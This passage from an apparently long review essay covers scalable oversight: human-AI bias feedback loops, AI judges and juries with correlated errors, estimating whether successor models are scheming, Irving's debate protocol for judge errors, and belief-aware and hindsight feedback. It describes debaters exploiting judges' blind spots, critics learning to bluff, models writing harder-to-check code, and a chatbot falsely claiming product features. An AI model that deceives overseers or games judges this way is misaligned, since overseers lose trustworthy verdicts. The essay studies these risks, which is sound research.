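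In the first two experiments, people's choices showed 37% and 46% as much bias as the most stereotyped advice. When the advice fully contradicted stereotypes, the figures were 21% and 29%. Allan and colleagues conclude that advice spreads a bias more easily than it corrects one. But the bias people started with raises the first pair of figures and lowers the second, so the difference in the advice's influence may be smaller than it appears.

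In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a tissue sample. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples. It was always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells and always right about the rest. The students then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

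Students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misjudged 29% of the samples with 40% dark cells when they had its help, and 19% after it was gone. On samples with 60% dark cells, which were just as hard but which the AI had judged correctly, their error rates were 5% and 3%. Much of the bias therefore remained, at least for the few minutes of the test. It didn't clearly spread to new cases. On samples split evenly between dark and light cells, 54% of the students' answers followed the AI's bias, about what we would expect from guessing.

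Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the 40% samples with the AI's help and 7% without it. Their error rate was significantly lower than the uninformed group's only in the second half of the assisted phase, so the evidence that this information protected them is limited. In a later experiment, people who had been warned still made more errors with the biased AI than people who worked without AI.

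### When does a bias grow from round to round?

Suppose that in each round a model learns from people's verdicts and people then judge with that model's help. If each round multiplies the bias by a factor k, a starting bias of b₀ becomes

bₙ = kⁿb₀

after n rounds. With a starting bias of 3 points and a k of 0.5, only 0.2 points are left after four rounds. With a k of 2, the bias reaches 48 points, which in the face task means calling nearly every array sad.

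We can write k as the factor by which the model enlarges the bias, multiplied by the share of the model's bias that people take on. In the face experiment, the classifier enlarged the bias about five times, from 3.1 to 15.3 points, and people took on about 42% of the classifier's bias. This gives a k of about 2.1, or between 1.3 and 3 if we use the 95% interval for people's answers. The same calculation gives about 1.3 when people thought the AI was a person, 0.8 when they thought other people's answers came from an AI, and 0.3 when they knew they were learning from people.

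How much the model amplifies the judges' bias depends on how noisy their labels are. With accurate labels, the classifier didn't amplify the bias. If people still took on 42% of it, k would be 0.42 and the bias would die out over successive rounds. With random labels, the classifier amplified the bias by a factor of 17. The risk is therefore greatest on questions that judges find hard, which are the questions scalable oversight is meant for.

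How much of a bias people absorb also varies. In the dots experiment, they took on only about 8% of the algorithm's bias, though they took on about a fifth in a longer follow-up where they worked only with the biased algorithm. At 8%, a model would have to amplify a bias more than 12-fold to keep it from shrinking. In the tissue experiment, if we treat the errors on the 60% samples as normal, the uninformed students kept about 16% of the AI's bias after the AI was gone.

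Bias can persist even when k is below one, because people may bring the same error to every round. If each round adds c points of new bias, the total settles at c / (1 − k). If c is 3, the total settles at 6 points when k is 0.5 and 15 when k is 0.8.

We can't assume that the face experiment's k of 2.1 would hold over many rounds. The bias can't exceed 50 points, so the classifier couldn't enlarge a 15-point bias fivefold, and people might start to notice a very large bias. Glickman and Sharot also ran only one round and didn't train a second classifier on the answers of people who had learned from the first. Their data show that k can be greater than one, but not that it would stay above one in later rounds.

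### Beliefs that pass between people and models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses the loop over many rounds, using a mathematical model in which N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps collecting noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, which is based on everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own earlier evidence again when it returns in the AI's estimate.

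Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1,

and above that threshold the group is certain to settle on a false value. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be slightly more than 0.1.

The product on the left works much like k, but multiplies the weight of old beliefs instead of the size of an error. When it is greater than one, recycled evidence gains weight faster than new measurements do, so early mistakes become permanent and people become more confident in them. The threshold is less worrying than it seems for very large groups, because people and models probably give each individual less weight as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that fact-checking, and anything the AI learns independently of people, would work against lock-in.

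They then simulated the loop using only AI models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 nano played people with opinions on a topic, and another copy played an expert who summarised their opinions and reported back to them. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people were told how much to trust the expert and received no new evidence, so the convergence isn't very surprising. The topics were also matters of opinion, so the result doesn't show that the group converged on something false.

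Qiu and colleagues studied about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to fall faster, or rise more slowly, after each of three model updates. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active individuals, all six of their measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They aren't certain why the drops occurred. People can also write about a narrower range of ideas without becoming worse judges.

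Other studies suggest that mixing people and AI can preserve variety. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks of AI models lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed networks of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks.

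### Standards across generations of models

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases grow with each new generation of models, because models exaggerate biases in their training data and people adopt the biases of models they work with. Both findings have support, but whether together they produce this growth depends on k, which the paper doesn't estimate.

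An assistant's standards can also change suddenly when a developer replaces the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which studied AI models that grade essays, found that upgrading the model shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a newer AI judge was consistently more lenient than the one it replaced. A developer who saw only the higher scores might think the work had improved. Human judges who took their standards from such an assistant might become more lenient too, but neither study tested people.

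No study seems to have run a full oversight protocol, such as debate or iterated amplification, with human judges over several generations of models. The face experiment comes closest, but it had only one round, and its AI gave verdicts without reasons. Qiu and colleagues list controlled trials with people as future work.

To test this properly, researchers would train a model on people's verdicts, have new people judge with its help, train the next model on their verdicts, and repeat. They would also need a second series of judges with the same amount of practice but no AI, because practice alone can improve people's judgement, as it seems to have done for the raters in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study. If everyone judged the same set of answers in every round, and only the judges with AI moved away from the answer key, that would be harmful drift.

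## Do AI judges or panels of judges remove the errors?

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and its standards stay the same until its developer changes the model or its instructions. But developers use AI judges mostly because people are slow and expensive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains that developers usually collect human ratings in advance, and by the time they use those ratings, the model in training may be writing quite different answers from the ones people rated. An AI judge can score each new answer immediately.

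Agreement with people can't show that an AI judge avoids their errors. Supporters of AI judges often point out that strong language models match human preferences more than 80% of the time. But suppose people choose the right one of two answers 75% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with them on only 75% of questions, so a judge that agrees on 80% must share their mistakes on at least 5% of questions.

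AI judges seem to share some human biases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* cites evidence that human annotators, like AI judges, sometimes favour long answers or options in a certain position. Other AI mistakes look less human. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from AISI, gives the hypothetical example of a research agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. A human researcher is unlikely to do this.

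### Weak judges of stronger models

Kenton and colleagues ran an early test of AI judges in 2024, using nine sets of questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones. When debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see, judges did better with debate than when answering alone, but no better than when they could read the article themselves. On other questions, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage.

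Judges were more accurate with open debate than with open consultancy when the stronger model was wrong, and only slightly less accurate when it was right. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges had been trained mostly to answer questions directly, with little training in weighing arguments.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested newer models and looked for what makes a judge benefit from debate. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle. A copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. The weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic.

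The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages one score for right solutions and another for wrong ones. Each score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

For wrong solutions, TP is the number of wrong solutions the judge called wrong, FP is the number of right solutions it called wrong, and FN is the number of wrong solutions it called right. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts them all is 70% accurate. But its F1 is 0.82 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

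The last two columns of the table come from a review of transcripts and show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
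| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

A judge didn't need to be good at solving the problems itself to benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles alone and still gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems alone and gained almost nothing. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this. Those judges also checked less once a critic had given its view, and tended to summarise that view.

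Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, with little change in the share of right ones they rejected. This is a gain in sensitivity, and it is the kind of gain that matters most for training. The critic's first statement produced the whole gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant didn't close the gap with debate.

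The researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so some other ability could explain the difference. The first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

In the pairs that benefited, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer could have got about equally good verdicts by letting the critic decide. The reason to keep a separate judge is that a critic might be dishonest, but these critics weren't in training and weren't rewarded for misleading anyone. Google DeepMind's experiments with debate training show that critics can learn to bluff when rewarded for winning. We don't know whether a judge that makes good use of a helpful critic would also resist one that bluffs.

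### Does an account of the work fool an AI judge?

AI systems often submit an answer with a description of the steps they took. The description may be inaccurate, and it could lead a judge to assume that someone has already checked the answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with five AI overseers and 19 restaurant recommendation tasks.

In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Half of the AI assistant's recommendations met all three criteria, and the other half failed exactly one. The overseer also saw customer reviews, and whenever the recommendation was wrong, one of the reviews exposed the error.

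The researchers wrote four versions of the assistant's account of its work. The first was blank, the second listed four brief steps, and the third went through every criterion. The fourth also claimed that the assistant had double-checked a particular criterion, which was false when the recommendation was wrong. The reviews had labels showing which restaurant they described in only half of the trials.

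The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors with every version of the accounts, but longer accounts made some overseers reject many more correct recommendations.

| Overseer | Correct recommendations rejected, unlabelled reviews | Correct recommendations rejected, labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
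| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% → 30% | No clear change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% → 37% | No change |

The arrows go from no account to the fullest account. With unlabelled reviews, the rises for the two Claude models weren't statistically significant and Gemma's was only just significant, so the difference between Gemma and the Claude models is less certain than it looks.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts changed the overseers' criterion but not their sensitivity. For all five overseers together, with unlabelled reviews, sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.42 to 2.68, and the criterion rose from 0.94 to 1.58, where a positive number means leaning towards rejection. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%.

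The claim about sensitivity depends on very few judgments. The overseers missed about four of 285 errors with no account, and none when the account covered every criterion. If they had still missed four, d′ would have fallen from about 2.5 to 1.9, and we would conclude that the detailed account had made them worse at telling errors from correct work. When judges catch nearly every error, the two explanations are hard to separate.

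The overseers' stated reasons partly support the researchers' view. When the reviews were unlabelled, overseers cited the difficulty of telling which restaurant a review described in about 60% of their wrongful rejections. None gave this reason once the reviews were labelled. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, they said that no review positively confirmed one of the criteria, as if a claim without proof must be false. A judge who reasons this way has more to doubt in a longer account, because it makes more claims.

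In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, by contrast, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts made human raters more likely to agree with it. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues tested no people and told their AI overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims. Still, we can't assume that an AI judge will have the same bias as the people it replaces, or that a safeguard against people's overtrust will help with an AI judge that is too distrustful.

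Too much suspicion is also harmful. The researchers estimate that adding the detailed account would be worthwhile only if missing an error were about 15 times as bad as rejecting correct work. With the fullest account and unlabelled reviews, Qwen rejected 96% of correct recommendations and practically all the wrong ones, so its verdicts would be nearly useless in training. Qwen was also about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100 on average) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).

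In this experiment, the overseer could always see the evidence against each wrong answer, so we don't know whether a convincing account would hide an error that was harder to find. Such errors are the main concern of scalable oversight.

### Judges that confer

Single judges have such different habits that it seems natural to let several of them discuss a verdict. Researchers often call this multi-agent debate, but unlike in the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judges themselves argue.

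Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether debate between models reduces the biases of AI judges. A judge scored two answers to the same request. A second model, whose instructions encouraged it to disagree, then criticised the verdict and gave its own scores. The judge could revise its verdict, and the debate continued for three rounds. The researchers compared this with meta-judging, in which several models judge separately and another model either picks the best of their judgments or writes a new one.

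They measured bias by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. The table shows how much less consistent the verdicts were, on average, than a single judge's.

| Bias | What the researchers changed | After one round of debate | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Swapped the order of the answers | 9.4 points | No clear change |
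| Verbosity | Made one answer longer | 8.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Bandwagon | Said that most people preferred one answer | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Chain of thought | Told the judge to reason step by step first | 11.1 points | 2.0 points |

Across all four, consistency fell by about 8 points after one round of debate and hardly changed in the next two. Larger models were also affected. When two copies of DeepSeek-V3 debated, the judge's consistency after a swap fell from 82% to 72% on one of the two datasets. Meta-judging lowered consistency by only 1.4 points on average, and the drop was clear only when the meta-judge saw two judgments rather than three or four.

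Ma and colleagues say that debate amplifies bias, but their measure can't fully separate bias from unpredictability. A judge that sometimes changes its verdict at random will seem inconsistent even if it has no preference for long answers or for whichever answer comes first. A critic encouraged to disagree could easily make a judge less predictable. Running the identical debate twice would show how much of the fall comes from unpredictability. The chain-of-thought result is even harder to interpret, since a judge that changes its verdict after more careful reasoning may have corrected a mistake.

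There is better evidence that the critic's own bias matters. The researchers used PINE, a model modified so that the order of the answers can't affect it, as the critic for GPT-4o mini. On one dataset, GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped 79% of the time when it judged alone, 65% after three rounds with a copy of itself, and 83% after three rounds with PINE. PINE was less useful with a meta-judge, which chose PINE's judgments less often than it would have by chance. PINE runs on an older model, so the meta-judge may have passed it over because other judges wrote more convincing explanations.

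This evidence doesn't show whether debate in front of a judge has the same problem. It is consistent, though, with a result from Carro and colleagues, who had copies of Claude discuss a debate until they agreed, which made the panel slightly less accurate. Kenton and colleagues also cite work on reasoning problems in which multi-agent debate did no better than a majority vote among the same number of answers.

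### Judges that make the same mistakes

Voting without discussion avoids this kind of influence but leaves shared mistakes in place. To measure how much two models have in common, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a score called CAPA. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. CAPA therefore subtracts the agreement we would expect from their accuracy:

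CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that both models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and every question has n options, expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1).

Two unrelated models that each choose the right option on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of the questions. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is about 0.42. A CAPA of zero means that two models agree no more than unrelated models with the same accuracy would.

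The researchers then had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves. This was partly because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

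The researchers compare this to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge could produce the same result without favouritism. If it relies on its own knowledge to check answers, it will accept any answer that repeats its own mistake. Using a judge from another company won't solve the problem if that judge makes the same mistakes.

More capable models also seem to make more similar mistakes. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. These are correlations among models from early 2025 or before, so we can't be sure the trend has continued.

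Shared mistakes also limit what one model can learn from another. In 180 training runs, the researchers trained stronger models on labels from weaker supervisors, as Burns and colleagues had. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their supervisors' 79.2%. Students gained more on tasks where they were less like their supervisors, but this relationship became much weaker once the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy.

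Recent work suggests that large panels contain much less independent evidence than they seem to. The formula for the variance of a panel's error implies that K judges with an average error correlation of ρ are worth about

K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39, which makes a panel of nine worth about 2.2 judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

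*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, so even a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it appears. Choosing judges from different model families, giving them different styles of instruction or training them with different random seeds didn't eliminate the shared errors. On one dataset, judges from the same family made more similar mistakes than judges from different families, but the panel was still worth only about 3.4 independent judges.

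A developer who ignores these correlations can also draw false conclusions from experiments. The researchers formed thousands of panels from the judges' verdicts on about 100 pairs of answers each. On one set of questions, 79% of the panels gave a significant result when the test counted every vote as independent, but only 52% did when it counted each pair of answers once.

### When AI judges assess AI safety

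These correlations would matter a great deal if AI systems took over research on whether their successors are safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the chance that the next one is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research tries to deceive anyone.

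Part of the argument is that training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the rest. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. If training removes the 76 they catch, 8 obvious and 16 subtle mistakes remain, and the same reviewers would catch only 43% of them. After another round of training, they would catch 24% of the rest.

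In this example, the total number of mistakes also falls, from 100 to 24 and then to about 14, so training has improved the work. But people may judge the work by the number of mistakes they find. They would find about 3 of the last 14 and might believe that almost nothing is wrong. The outcome is worse if training also creates new mistakes that reviewers can't see, as it did when Wen and colleagues' models learned to write programs that were harder to check.

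AI reviewers would help if they caught mistakes that people miss. But if people's ratings trained both the AI researcher and the reviewer, the reviewer may miss those mistakes too. According to the paper, agents with the same weights, training data and reward model will tend to share errors, and people can feel pressure to rush when agents produce far more research than they can read.

The paper's other main topic is how to combine evidence. In its example, ten papers each suggest that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. Suppose the model initially has a 50% chance of being a schemer. A safe model would pass the test in every paper, and a scheming one would pass each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all ten has about a 0.1% chance of being a schemer.

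Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The chance that the model is scheming is then

0.2 / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 17%,

ignoring the tiny chance that it passes all ten tests by luck when the theory is right. More papers based on the same theory would barely change this figure. Each paper could be entirely correct about its own results, and a panel of judges could correctly approve every one of them. The error comes from counting them as ten separate reasons for confidence.

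People make this mistake too, and not only in AI safety. The paper mentions one method from work on safety cases, which is to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. But some shared assumptions will be unknown, and three papers can depend on each other in ways that don't appear when we compare them in pairs.

Existing oversight protocols do not solve the problem either. In debate, a claim usually breaks down into steps that together imply the conclusion, so a judge who checks a step knows what follows from it. A safety assessment combines many uncertain findings, and the judge would need to know how likely each one is and how they are related. Some of the smaller questions would still be hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next model. The paper accepts that splitting up the assessment is useful if the parts are easier to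 judge than the whole, but leaves open whether they would be.

This is an argument about future research, not a measurement of current systems. How strong it is depends on how much evidence an assessment needs. If one decisive experiment were enough, most of the problem would be avoided. A developer could also ask an agent to choose a few key papers for people to study closely, but the assessment would then depend on whether the agent chose the right ones.

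## Can oversight be designed to tolerate systematic human error?

Judges will always have some blind spots, so a protocol that reaches the right answer despite them would be useful. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), a purely theoretical post, sketches how debate might do this. Geoffrey Irving works at AISI and co-wrote the 2018 paper that proposed debate.

Irving treats the human judge as a function H that maps a question x to a probability distribution H(x) over answers, since the same person may answer differently on different occasions. A procedure M settles a hard question by breaking it into a tree of smaller ones, asking H the questions at the ends of the branches, and combining the answers. Running M in full would take far too long, so debate acts as a shortcut that needs only a few human answers. M(H) is the procedure run with answers from a real,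 fallible human, and the safety claim is that its result is safe.

M can deal with random error by repeating a question, but repetition won't help if the judge nearly always says that 91 is prime. M then has to avoid the error by asking a different question, such as whether 7 × 13 equals 91.

Irving thinks this asks a lot of M. He would rather start with a procedure that is safe only if people make no errors, or only random ones, and then strengthen it using a modest assumption:

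H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ.

Nobody has to know which questions these are. Irving hopes that developers can deal with known errors by other means.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

In Irving's protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may also choose a set of questions, making up no more than ε of μ, and replace the judge's answers to them with any he likes. Alice wins only if her argument survives every replacement Bob could make. If the assumption about H is true, Bob can correct every answer the judge gets wrong, so a false claim should lose.

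The prime-counting debate shows both the protection and its drawback. There are 25 primes up to 100, but a judge who thinks 91 is prime would count 26. Suppose the 100 numbers are equally likely and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule the judge on one number. If Alice claims 26, Bob corrects the answer for 91 and wins. But Alice also loses if she honestly claims 25, because Bob can leave the judge's answers unchanged, and they add up to 26. She needs a claim that holds whichever answer Bob changes, if any, such as "there are between 25 and 27 primes".

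The protection fails if ε is too small. If the judge also thinks 87 is prime (it is 3 × 29), the judge's count is 27. Alice can then win by claiming that there are between 26 and 28 primes, because Bob can correct only one of the two mistakes.

A larger ε guards against more mistakes but leaves more true claims without a winning argument. For example, Bob can defeat the claim that a program has no security holes by overruling the judge about any one part of the program. A comparison of two transit designs could survive if its conclusion holds even when up to three of its 64 estimates are wrong. Prover-estimator debate also rejects true claims that lack a robust argument.

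Irving's result also assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, Bob could overrule only sets of questions he can describe efficiently, so he might miss human mistakes that follow no simple pattern. Irving expects something useful would still be true, but isn't confident.

The set is hard even to describe, because it may cover an astronomical number of questions. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Cliff decides whether to overrule the judge on each question, and is reset after each one so that he can't adapt his answers as the debate goes on. Asking him random questions from μ shows whether he overrules too often. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance. Irving would like to build up Cliff's choices during the debate instead, but doesn't know how to divide the allowance when different branches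 include some of the same questions.

### Which questions, and how many errors?

The assumption about ε means little until we know whether μ describes the questions people normally face or the questions trained debaters bring to the judge. These may be very different. Suppose a judge is wrong about one everyday question in 1,000, but debaters learn to steer half of their debates to questions the judge gets wrong. The judge is then wrong in half of the debates. Irving concludes that a low error rate on everyday questions isn't enough for safety.

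Bob's power to overrule the judge would block false claims in this example, but it could also block true ones. Questions that are rare in everyday life use up almost none of his allowance, so he could overrule the judge on nearly every question that came up. Measuring ε on the debaters' own questions avoids this loophole, and a developer can identify those questions by watching trained debaters. But ε would then have to be at least 50%, and few arguments still hold after losing half of their support.

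In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving's first suggestion was to have larger teams with more expertise and more time answer some of the questions, and see how often the ordinary judge disagrees with them. If this found no mistakes in a random sample of 300 questions, we could be about 95% confident that the judge's error rate was below 1%. The method works only if the developer knows μ, which Irving says is hard, and it can't reveal mistakes that the experts share with the judge.

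The other suggestion is for the developer to raise ε until the AI stops making progress on a task such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing". It gives the judge as much protection as the task allows, but that may be less than the judge's actual error rate requires.

Dai also gave an analogy that suggests Alice's position may be hopeless. In it, the judge can say whether any computer program will eventually stop, and Alice and Bob are debating one particular program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all the judge's answers, so Bob can overrule every one of them. The same could happen with ordinary questions. If a claim depends on 64 out of 10,000 equally likely questions, or 0.64% of them, and ε is 1%, Bob can overrule the answers to all 64.

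Irving's reply doesn't address the analogy. Dai asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the question, and in the version with Cliff, he does. Making Bob choose beforehand might help, because he couldn't then target a particular claim, but he would have to work out even more in advance.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that human mistakes need a much richer theory. People make more errors when they are tired, rushed, stressed or being manipulated, and manipulation pushes their errors in the direction the manipulator wants. In Irving's model, H's answer depends only on the question. A real debater could change the judge's state of mind before asking the question that matters. An ε measured on calm, rested judges might therefore be far too low.

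### Making blind spots harder to reach

A diverse jury could protect against systematic errors without anyone having to choose ε. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk.

Suppose a debate can end at any of 64 claims, and each judge is firmly wrong about 5% of such claims, independently of the other judges. A debater who knows which claims a single judge gets wrong can find one to exploit in 96% of debates. If three judges decide by majority vote, the debater needs a claim that misleads at least two of them. Only 0.7% of claims do that, but the debater can still find one among the 64 in 37% of debates. With nine judges, this falls to about 0.2% of debates. But if 1% of claims mislead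 every judge, the debater can win at least 47% of the time against any number of judges.

The gap between 0.7% and 37% is the difference between average and worst-case performance. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider the worst case crucial. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments measured only the average. Their debaters argued for assigned statements and couldn't look for claims that would mislead the whole panel. Confidence-weighted voting gave the best results among their human panels, but they didn't test how well a jury would resist a debater trained to beat it. Discussion with varied AI models didn't help people significantly more than discussion among themselves.

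AI juries have been disappointing for a different reason, which is that their members' errors are correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared juries' actual accuracy with the accuracy predicted if their members' errors were independent. For juries of copies of one model, the prediction was typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points. Accounting for the correlation reduced the gap to less than one point.

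On one dataset, the correlation was at least 0.94 for copies of the Qwen3 models, so nine judges were equivalent to barely more than one independent judge. For the MiniMax models it was about 0.7, making nine judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Juries from different model families also did worse than independent judges would have when all their members had the same prompt. Stronger judges had weaker biases. Swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict of Qwen3-1.7B 32% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one may therefore help more than adding copies of the weak one.

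*RoPoLL*, which combines theory with experiments on 13 AI judges, protects a jury against members that fail badly, for example by flattering the model or refusing to answer. If four judges give scores of 4, 5, 5 and 6 and a broken one gives 100, the mean is 24 but the median is still 5. *RoPoLL* uses a robust average to limit the effect of such outliers, and its theory covers juries in which up to half of the members are adversarial. This doesn't help if most judges share a mistake, because a robust average would then discount the few who are right.

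### Reinterpreting the rater's approval

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose that developers account for raters' mistaken beliefs when learning from their feedback, rather than try to correct those beliefs. They start from a case where raters approved of a simulated robot hand because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only hovering in front of the ball. A developer who knows what the raters believed can conclude that they like grasping and reward that instead of hovering.

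In their model, people judge behavior by its features. Each feature has a value, and the rating is the sum of those values, weighted by how strongly the rater believes each feature is present. Suppose the features are grasping the ball and knocking over a cup. A rater gives 10 points to a video in which they believe the hand grasped the ball without touching the cup, and 4 points to one in which they believe it grasped the ball but also knocked over the cup. Grasping the ball must therefore be worth 10 points and knocking over the cup −6.

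If the hand in the first video was only blocking the view, ordinary training would give 10 points for blocking the view. The belief model gives zero, because the hand did nothing the rater cares about. The belief model can also give −6 to a hand that knocks over the cup without grasping the ball, even though the rater has never seen this happen.

Some patterns of belief don't provide enough information to determine the rater's values. If the rater thinks the cup fell in every video where the hand grasped the ball, a rating of 4 for such a video shows only that the values of the two events add up to 4. They could be 10 and −6, or 2 and 2. Lang and Forré call this uncertainty the ambiguity. If nothing is known in advance about the values, the ambiguity vanishes exactly when scaling and adding the rater's beliefs can reproduce every combination of features that could really occur. This method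 can't determine the value of a feature that the rater never believes is present, such as a hidden security hole.

The method depends on knowing what the rater believed. If the rater was only half convinced that the hand had grasped the ball, a rating of 10 means that grasping is worth 20. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, or even list all the features that person cares about. They prove that a broader model of the rater can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Their preliminary proposal is to build such a model from a large AI model's internal representations, and they leave experiments to later work.

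The developer also needs to know what the AI did. One of the paper's examples is a mathematical proof that the rater isn't competent to check. A belief model may show that the rater approved the proof because it looked correct, and so values correctness. But someone still has to find out which proofs are correct in order to reward them. The method also takes the rater's values as given. It can correct for a false belief about a robot hand, but not for a moral blind spot, which would become part of the reward.

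### Judging after the consequences

A developer could give raters more information before they decide, instead of correcting for a false belief after the verdict. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that people who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, so the AI can raise their rating by making them too optimistic. They propose simulating what happens after the user acts on the advice, and collecting the rating only then.

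In one example, a customer wants a television with an 8K screen, but none of the three on offer has one. A chatbot that claims two of them do will please the customer at first. If the customer buys one and the simulation shows its lower resolution, the rating will drop.

The researchers trained small Llama models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger Llama model played the user, simulated the consequences and gave the ratings. For each task, they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and tested the trained advisers on 1,200 further cases. The adviser could see the true features of every option, but the user had to ask about them.

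They measured how much the advice really helped by giving the user's choice a score:

- zero if the user chose nothing
- −1 if the choice didn't meet the user's requirement
- the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid, if it did

Someone who paid $500 when a suitable television cost $400 would therefore score 0.8.

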